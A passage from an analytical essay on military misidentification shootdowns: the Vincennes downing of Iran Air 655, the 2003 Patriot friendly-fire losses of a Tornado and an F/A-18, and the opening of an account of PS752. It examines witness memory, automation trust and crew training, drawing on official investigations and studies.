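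Many of the other memories may come from after the impact. Several people recalled a height of about 7,800 feet, and one said he could not get the number out of his mind. The tapes show the aircraft passing through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty used this to explain one supervisor's memory. It could also explain others, including that of the operator who remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when it was still 15 miles away.

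The ship's written account also contained the error. A message sent that afternoon, before any investigator had arrived, described an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and sending a military code. Once the crew shared an account, later agreement between witnesses was weaker evidence that each had seen a descent for himself.

### "Scenario fulfilment"

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who expects a particular situation may reject data that do not fit it and perceive or report data that do. In this case the coordinator had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, so he reported what an attacking F-14 would do.

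The original wording was cautious. Crist quotes one of the specialists as saying the concept "could seem" to apply, and Fogarty wrote that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Fogarty applied the idea mainly to one man's reports and did not argue that everyone in the room had imagined that the aircraft was diving.

*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a study of how investigators piece together such events, quotes a medical assessment that seems to contradict Fogarty. The assessment considered it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most with long experience of the equipment, would all misperceive their displays in the same way. Roberts took the passage from the memoir of Rogers, who had an obvious interest in defending his crew. She attributes it to the same medical team, but the visit she describes ended on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty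 submitted his report, so it may come from a separate assessment.

The two views are also easier to reconcile than they appear. Five independent misreadings would be surprising, but it would not be surprising if one or two wrong reports were repeated by colleagues and later mixed with memories of the falling aircraft. In October 1988, five psychologists told Congress that predictable failures of judgement under stress had contributed to the shootdown, but Roberts notes that they based this on the official report and its endorsements. They therefore gave an expert reading of Fogarty's evidence but no new observations of the crew.

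Scenario fulfilment therefore remains a reasonable explanation of why the coordinator made his mistake and why his superiors found it believable. It is hard to test against the alternatives because the tape recorded no voices, and its data would be the same whether he swapped two numbers under stress or unconsciously distorted the readings to fit his expectations.

### The two lives of track 4474

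Rogers had a different explanation, which Dotterway developed and tested in her thesis after interviewing him. It begins with the change of track number from 4474 to 4131 and goes like this:

1. Each ship had its own block of track numbers. The Vincennes had 4400 to 4576 and gave the airliner 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides saw the same aircraft. Her block was 3400 to 3576, but she used a number from outside it, 4130. She dropped off the datalink briefly and then reported the aircraft again as 4131.
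3. Aegis recognised that 4474 and 4131 were one aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474. It did not alert the operators.
4. Far to the south-east, the destroyer USS Spruance gave the number 4474 to an A-6, an American attack jet from the carrier USS Forrestal. The British ship HMS Manchester passed this track into the network that the Vincennes was using.
5. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and read out the data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

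The tapes support part of this. When an operator briefly called up 4474 at 06:52, the distant aircraft that appeared was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. His fire-control console had followed the airliner under that number a few minutes earlier, so he may have been looking for it. Two other crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385 before it was hit. Another remembered a height of 12,000 feet at 06:52, when the airliner was at about 8,400.

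Dotterway also compared the crew's recollections with the tapes statistically. All the remembered heights together fell only loosely with time, with a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfectly straight downward line. When she removed the recollections that agreed with the tapes and two that fitted neither pattern, the correlation was −0.84. Adding the reading for track 4474 brought it to −0.90. She concluded that the crew had been looking at two aircraft.

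This test is much less convincing than the matching speeds, because removing the memories of a climb leaves a clearer descent whatever the source of the remaining memories. Men who remembered the wreckage falling, or who had absorbed one another's stories, could have produced the same pattern.

The timing is also a problem. Aegis dropped track number 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, but the coordinator reported a descent later, in the last half minute before the captain decided to fire. The coordinator also remembered the number changing to 4131 while the aircraft was more than 30 miles away, so the old number probably didn't mislead him. And the crew had already identified the aircraft as an F-14 at least a minute before anyone called up the A-6's data.

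Fogarty dismissed a mix-up on the datalink because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but the theory concerns the number 4474, so his reason doesn't rule it out. However, 4474 belonged to the Vincennes's own block, so the theory can be true only if the Spruance used a number reserved for another ship. The main source for Rogers's question and the spoken reply is his own account.

*The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) returned to the theory and asked how far the exchange of numbers "could have been a factor". The evidence supports little more than that possibility. An operator saw another aircraft's data under the airliner's old number at a critical moment, but it is not known whether he said it aloud or whether the captain heard it. The theory might explain an early report of a descent or some of the remembered speeds, but not the whole identification.

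### Did the errors change the decision?

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation report disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist wrote that it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this one piece of information was unlikely to have settled the issue. Rogers testified that it was one piece among many.

Crist and Crowe differ partly over the timing. Crist describes the air-warfare officer telling Captain Rogers about a descent and an attack profile during the final minute and 40 seconds. Crowe counts only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of falling altitude and the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported Crowe as saying that Rogers already had permission to fire by then.

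But Rogers had also had permission to fire at 20 miles and had not used it, because he had detected none of the radar emissions he expected from an attacking fighter. He then decided to fire at about 10 miles, perhaps because of the reported descent, or simply because the aircraft would soon be too close for him to use his missiles effectively. Both gave him reason to fire at almost the same moment, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each mattered.

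Crowe did not consider the F-14 identification critical either, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as a threat anyway. This may be true of the final decision, but the identification also had earlier effects. The admiral had agreed to the engagement of an F-14. Some of the ship's warnings were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have had good reason to ignore them. Crews on other ships heard that an F-14 was approaching before they had formed their own view.

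Fogarty was less sure than Crowe that the errors made no difference. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computer system. Those data showed a steady climb, a civilian code and no military code.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone, but Crist gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, partly because publicity would turn a private correction into a punishment, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed.

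### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and shared its tracks over the datalink. Its captain, David Carlson, heard that the contact was an F-14 and had his crew illuminate it with a missile-control radar, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back. The contact did not react, and an airliner would not have, because airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar.

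Carlson accepted the mistaken identification of the aircraft as an F-14 but still judged that it was not a threat and that he should not shoot. He told the U.S. Naval Institute that it was climbing and slow, gave off no radar emissions and was flying in the middle of his missiles' range. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship.

His situation was easier than Rogers's. The aircraft was heading for the Vincennes and would only pass the Sides, he was not in a gunfight, and nobody was telling him that it was diving. His judgement still shows that "F-14" and "attacker" were separate conclusions, even under the same rules of engagement, but Rogers might not have been able to reach the same judgement with the information he was given.

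Some of Carlson's crew saw a code in the 6700 series and decided that the aircraft was a "haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular airliner on this route. They said they told an officer, but that officer did not recall hearing it. Fogarty's timeline puts the identification at 06:51, almost three minutes before the launch, while the Naval Institute's account puts it at almost the same moment as the launch. If Fogarty's time is right, crew on a ship connected to the Vincennes by datalink had correctly identified the aircraft while there was still time to pass that on.

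Carlson himself did not challenge the Vincennes. When he heard that Rogers intended to fire, he went through his reasons again and wondered what he had missed. The cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team, and he thought, "He must know something I don't know." The admiral's staff reasoned similarly, and Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons for the admiral's consent. But an operator had identified the aircraft as an F-14, and Aegis had only displayed that identification, so the ship's better equipment led others to trust an operator's judgement.

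### What the critics added

The sharpest public criticism came from Carlson. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports on his 1989 article, which said that other officers called the ship "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was not its strong point. Carlson had played a part in the event himself, and he later accepted some of the responsibility because he had not pressed Rogers, his fellow captain, to look again.

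The Naval Institute's account gives more specific grounds. In that account, the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters at about 06:40 GMT and received permission to fire on the gunboats a minute later. The gunboats did not turn towards her until 06:42, a time that Crowe confirmed to Congress in 1992. The unclassified investigation does not mention the crossing or that time, and describes the boats as closing in when the captain asked for permission to fire.

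The gunfight explains much of what led to the misidentification, including Captain Rogers's divided attention and his suspicion that the aircraft was part of a joint attack. Fogarty treated the fight as something Iran had imposed on the ship. If Rogers could have stayed out of it, he also had some control over how little time and attention he would have for an unknown aircraft. Rogers said he went north to bring his helicopter, which had reported gunfire, back under the protection of his missiles.

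Roberts also reports a complaint by the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles that investigators never interviewed key witnesses, including commanders on the Forrestal. Those commanders might have helped establish where the A-6 was. She warns more generally that a timeline can make one event look like the cause of the next just because it came first.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, conducted its own investigation. According to the Naval Institute, the US Navy acknowledged in a report to the agency that only one of the warnings was clear enough for the pilot to know it was meant for him. The Sides sent that warning about 40 seconds before the launch. Unlike the earlier ones, it included the aircraft's transponder code, 6760. The pilot would have known from the code that he was in danger, and the Americans could have used it to recognise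 that the aircraft might be an airliner.

### The changes recommended

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended changing parts of the design. He wanted officers to be able to show altitude directly on the large screens, and he asked the navy to find the best way to make the range gate of the IFF box follow the selected aircraft. Crowe, who had watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the system, suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He wanted the most important data separated from the rest so that the captain and his assistants would not have to look back and forth between displays.

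Fogarty proposed taking the radio duties away from the air-warfare officer, strengthening the position of the coordinator below him, and including airliner-like flights in missile exercises. New warnings would include an aircraft's transponder code and its position relative to a known place. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm or reject any important report, such as one of a change in height, that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

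Carlucci approved the recommendations as amended and sent them to the navy in August 1988. His approval does not show which display changes the navy later installed or whether they worked. A recommendation to study stress in ships like the Vincennes was followed by a long research programme on decisions in combat.

None of the recommendations dealt with track numbers changing. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up on the datalink, so he had no reason to make a recommendation about it. According to Dotterway, Aegis could replace the track number of an aircraft the crew was watching, and free the old number for another aircraft, without alerting anyone.

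## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot's software labelled two friendly jets as incoming missiles, and the soldiers at the screens had very little time to discover the error. The wrong identity came from the computer, whereas on the Vincennes people had supplied it and the computer had displayed it.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion command centre directs several batteries. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

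According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries were in Iraq and the neighbouring countries to shoot down ballistic missiles, which coast towards their target along a high arc. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a friendly jet was in danger mainly if the system misclassified it as a missile.

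### Tornado ZG710

Late on 22 March (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), two British Tornado bombers were returning from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun to descend towards its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. They got no IFF reply and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both airmen instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

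Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A broad rule makes sense when designers do not know which enemy a battery will face. But in Kuwait the enemy was known and many friendly jets were flying, so the same rule was much more dangerous.

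The crew may also have counted the missing IFF reply twice. It was one of the criteria for the label, and the timeline in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, puts the IFF question after the classification. The crew could easily have taken the lack of a reply as confirmation of the label, even though querying a broken transponder a second time gives no new information.

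### Why the IFF failed

The Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, worked when ground crew checked it before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, though this is weaker evidence than a recorded reply. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board ruled out that he had turned the equipment off. It considered a power supply failure the most likely explanation, because some such failures might not show up in the cockpit.

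The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Ministry of Defence lists this as a contributory factor, which is slightly puzzling. The codes could have saved the Tornado only if the power failure had left the aircraft's Mode 1 working rather than disabling the whole transponder, and the summary does not specify which happened.

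The battery had trouble getting the codes partly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

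The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for friendly aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem. But the planners who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the route led the aircraft towards one. The crew did not know that their IFF had failed, so they had no reason to follow the separate procedure for aircraft without working IFF.

### One minute or ten seconds

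According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had "about one minute" to decide whether to engage. The Army psychologist Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. He uses this figure as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although the system had labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. He does not say when the 10 seconds began. The figures would agree if the minute began when the symbol appeared and the 10 seconds covered only the last step before launch, but neither document confirms this.

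Even a short wait would probably have saved the aircraft. The British board believed that the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting was also risky, because if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have destroyed the radar in the meantime. But the Army had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or false alarms.

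### Two official emphases

Britain and the United States both published conclusions on 14 May 2004. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He cited the IFF failure, the wide classification criteria, and rules of engagement that were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The board had listed eight contributory factors, and five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolated operation, and IFF procedures.

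According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, concluded that the transponder's failure had led to the misidentification, that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, and that nobody had been negligent.

The two accounts hardly disagree about the facts. The British board also found that the crew had obeyed the rules and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The accounts differ in what they try to explain. Transponders fail fairly often, and a procedure that lets an ordinary failure lead to a missile launch is poor even if everybody follows it. The British emphasis therefore seems more useful.

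### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile at the battery. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no American casualties. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, writes that the missile destroyed the battery.

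Within two days of the Tornado's loss, an American pilot fired a real anti-radiation missile at a Patriot crew.

A pilot can tell from a radar lock that he is being tracked, but not by whom. Ding reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. If friendly radars do this regularly, a lock is only weak evidence of an enemy. Much like the crews on the ground, the pilot had to judge it quickly and with his own life at risk.

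### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back from the Karbala area of central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot missiles destroyed his jet and killed him. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the investigation summary that Central Command published 20 months later.

According to that summary, one battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected what it thought was a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. The reports made both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

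*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives an account from inside the battalion. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had lived with its soldiers before and at the start of the invasion, but he had left by 2 April, so his account of that night comes from unnamed sources. They told him that the symbol on the second battery's screen looked highly credible and unlike any false track the crew had seen. It showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point at the battery's own position, and that several batteries were tracking the missile. Intelligence officers had also predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in exactly that area.

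Hawley gave a third account of the night in an essay ten years after his report on Patriot. The three accounts differ on what the crews were looking at and who, if anyone, decided to fire.

| Account | What the track was | How the launch began |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command's summary, as told by The Washington Post | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles |
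| Riggs | The F/A-18, shown as a ballistic missile | An officer at the command centre ordered the battery to bring up its launchers, which led to an automatic launch |
| Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars* | A false track with no missile behind it | The centre's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", and the system fired automatically |

### How one aircraft can become several missiles

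When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, Ding explains, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". Hawley likewise attributes the false track of 2 April to electromagnetic interference. Neither describes the process in detail, but a simplified calculation shows how such an error is possible. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return:

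distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a radar receives an echo of its neighbour's pulse and treats it as an echo of its own, it measures the wrong delay and so calculates the wrong distance. An error of 100 microseconds shifts the object's apparent position by 15 kilometres. If the error also grows by 7 microseconds every second, the object seems to move at about 1 kilometre per second, or three times the speed of sound. An aircraft flying at an ordinary speed would then appear to be as fast as the Iraqi missiles the crews were expecting.

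The same aircraft can cause the same interference in the neighbouring radar. Two batteries then report missiles for a single reason, so under Bayes' rule their agreement should count for less than two independent reports would. If the interference arose as Ding describes, the second radar helped cause it and so made a false track more likely, and the command centre then took that radar's report as confirmation.

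The strength of a second battery's report as evidence depends on whether the two batteries make their mistakes independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that each battery detects 90% of real missiles and reports a false one on one occasion in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, the second report multiplies the odds of a real missile by 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. If whatever fools the first battery also fools the second half the time, it multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. The crews could not tell from the screen which case applied. It is also unclear whether the second battery could already see the command centre's missile label when it reached its own conclusion. If it could, its report was even weaker evidence.

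### An order to get ready

According to Hawley, after the Tornado shootdown commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. They apparently wanted a second look at each target.

The safeguard turned a routine order to ready the launchers into an order to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so any launcher that came to ready would fire at the track at once. The tactical director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. His order came between the machine's label and the launch, but he apparently did not know that he was making the decision to fire.

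Hawley also explains how an interceptor could hit a jet that nobody had aimed at. The newer type of Patriot missile, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. In his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. He never believed the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged. Ten years earlier, Hawley had described the jet itself as misclassified, as Central Command did. Both descriptions could be correct if echoes from the jet produced the false track, but the public evidence does not show whether they did.

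### What the summary leaves out

The Washington Post pointed out that Central Command's summary does not explain how operators could mistake a jet's radar profile for that of a much faster missile. According to the Post, the summary also does not mention interference or ghost tracks. Another news report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, but that the summary gave no further detail.

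Investigators had less evidence than Fogarty had when he investigated the Vincennes shootdown. Riggs was told that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, and he had often heard soldiers complain that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board also wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents.

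Responsibility is equally unclear. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and clearly hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### False missiles before the shootdown

Riggs had already seen false missiles on the screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks for higher command, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them on the equipment, so the crews could not practise recognising them.

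According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Pilots did not hear about it either.

Ding regards the F/A-18 shootdown as the Patriot case that best fits the theory of "normal accidents", in which parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody could reasonably foresee. The history in Kuwait and Jordan makes that harder to accept, because soldiers had known about the false tracks for weeks, even if they did not know what caused them.

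Two other episodes in Riggs's account suggest that checking a track's speed could prevent a mistaken launch. An operator could press a tab to see whether a track was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. On 2 April the battery near Karbala launched before anyone had looked. About 100 miles further south, officers at another battery saw the second F/A-18's label change from unknown to ballistic missile. They also had orders to launch, but they had more time, looked at the flight data first and held fire.

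The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen missiles appear on their screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. They had authority to fire but did nothing because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but if one had been a real missile, the crew would have let it through out of the same distrust.

These details are uncertain. Riggs's Army sources told him that Patriot had shown the Tornado as a cruise missile, but the British board, which had the witness statements, says Patriot had shown it as an anti-radiation missile.

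### The Defense Science Board's numbers

The Defense Science Board set up a task force on Patriot in August 2003 and published a short summary of its classified report in January 2005. The task force counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four other countries, while the U.S. Army counted 41 and 13. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no Iraqi missile that the batteries engaged caused damage or deaths. The task force called this a substantial success.

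It also put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft up to 2.5 million times. Two shootdowns in 2.5 million possible observations is an error rate of less than one in a million. But the batteries fired at only eleven targets, and two were friendly, an error rate of 18% that Hawley calls unacceptable. Ding gets 25% because he includes the F-16 event, in which Patriot did not fire.

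The 18% is closer to what a crew needs to know about a missile label, but it is not the chance that a label was wrong, because crews did not fire at every track labelled a missile. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, only about 4% of the missile tracks on the screens were real.

That would also make it too simple to say that the crews believed whatever the computer showed them. They must have dismissed nearly all of the false tracks, sometimes with the manufacturer's help, but they did not dismiss the two that looked most convincing or left them the least time.

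The task force still thought trust was part of the problem. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had prepared for, but not a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The other two shortfalls it identified were Mode 4's poor performance and the weak links between air-defence systems.

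### Hawley and the Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the investigation files, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

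Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. In his 2017 essay he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few ambiguous objects fly there, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted enormous risks. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of every kind, and his early studies found its automatic rules too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised units against using the automatic mode.

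In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles left too little time for step-by-step human control, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, though there were anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

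His team identified several problems that led from there to the shootdowns of 2003. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully fix this and that crews' training did not cover the problem. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors but never tested that assumption. The culture of Patriot units also stressed "trusting the system without question".

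Crews trusted the system without understanding when it was likely to fail. The Army's own investigators criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". A soldier could pass every drill and still not understand the air battle. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the batteries and at the command centre.

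Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe how organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. People are bad at watching a system that nearly always works. They are slow to spot a fault and take over, and they lose the skill to do so because they hardly ever practise it. The report cites estimates that a novice needs 5,000 hours of practice, more than two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. Patriot operators usually moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

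Hawley argues that in such conditions a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one. The soldiers can intervene, but they have no good basis for doing so.

Hawley's evidence has limits. Vane asked him to explain how the branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, not to reconstruct them again. That question favours broad causes over details of the night. The team also had no comparison group of better-trained crews who faced the same tracks, and some of the key documents are classified, so outsiders cannot check how fairly the team used them. But Hawley had described the danger in a 1992 paper, eleven years before the war, which is harder to dismiss than an explanation put together afterwards. A specialist who had worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything. Hawley himself thinks only that researchers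 like him can predict the kinds of errors that will occur, not when or how often.

### What changed after 2003

The rules for firing changed fastest. After White's death, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask. The new rule protected aircraft by largely taking Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

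The British recommendations concerned the aircraft and the planning of its route. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a ground authority after take-off, and wanted the Tornado to have a cockpit warning that worked for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2004 that these changes were under way. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to Mode 4. It was still puzzled that such a well-known weakness had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

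For Patriot itself, the board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, with new software, displays and training to support this. The full report recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that adding the errors of 2003 to the training scenarios would not be enough, since the next war would produce different ones. Crews had to learn that the computer was usually right but sometimes wrong, without coming to distrust it in general.

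In December 2004 the U.S. Army stated that it was already applying the lessons. A major software upgrade, PDB-6, followed, and the Army tested it in 2006 together with a new fire coordination centre. The aim was to move the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team with a better view of the air battle. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that the test still produced frequent friendly-fire incidents and many of the conditions that had led to them in Iraq, such as lost tracks and broken network connections. The soldiers had completed their training events beforehand without reaching the required standard, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to the software and how much to the training. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than current training provided, but according to the request to release it,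 all was well with the system.

The next version, PDB-7, was tested between May 2012 and January 2013, according to DOT&E. By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added more oversight to the decision to fire. Instructors were teaching with incidents like those of 2003 and showing trainees how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and that operators still did not stay in the job long enough to master it. In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 kept happening, especially when events departed from the script.

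## Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit tracked a Boeing 737 climbing out of Tehran's international airport. The radar's direction setting was wrong by more than 90 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be coming from Iraq. The operator mistook it for a cruise missile and fired twice, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran set out this explanation in two reports, the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), published that July, and a final report in March 2021. Canada lost 55 citizens but could only send an expert to the Iranian investigation (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*). It therefore formed its own team of civil servants, who checked Iran's claims against videos, public records and classified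 intelligence. The team published its findings in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

Neither Iran nor Canada has published anything like the Aegis tapes from the Vincennes. The Iranian investigators wrote that they had access to the people and records they needed, but their final report treated most of the military's actions as outside its scope. The Canadian investigators could not see the unit's recorders or question its crew. Nearly all that is known about what happened inside the vehicle therefore comes from Iran's own account.

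### A night of waiting for an attack

On 3 January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad. At about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that American troops used. Iranian commanders expected a counterattack and put their air defences on the highest alert. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, whose force operated the missile unit that shot down PS752, later said the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. No American strike came that night, so the detections must have been false.

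The unit, a Tor-M1, reached its position west of Tehran around midnight. The Tor-M1 is a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles, has a range of 12 to 16 kilometres and usually has a crew of three or four. An attacking air force typically destroys such vehicles first, so the crew had reason to fear for their lives.

Civil flights continued meanwhile. Iran's military had assessed the risk of misidentifying an airliner as "very high" near the Iraqi border but "low" for departures from Tehran. Its only precaution for those departures, from about 04:00, was to approve each flight before the pilots could start their engines. Nobody warned the airlines. At 03:40 the American aviation authority had banned its own carriers from the area, citing possible "miscalculation or misidentification", but it did not send such notices to Ukraine.

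### From detection to impact

The times below are in Tehran time. Those given to the second come mostly from Iran's final report, as the Canadian team cites it. The July 2020 report puts several of them two or three seconds later and allows for an error of three seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | According to Iran, the unit moves about 100 metres, and the crew do not realign it properly with north |
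| 05:54 | Civil controllers ask the military to approve PS752, and it agrees |
| 06:07 | According to Iran, the crew switch the unit from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre, which does not receive the message |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a short, loud noise, and the flight data recorder stops |
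| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:16:11 | A fire breaks out on the aircraft |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground near Shahriar, southwest of Tehran |

The operator fired 43 seconds after he detected the aircraft and 20 seconds after he tried to report it. Hajizadeh told a press conference that the operator had 10 seconds to decide. It is unclear when those 10 seconds began, as with Hawley's 10 seconds for the Tornado.

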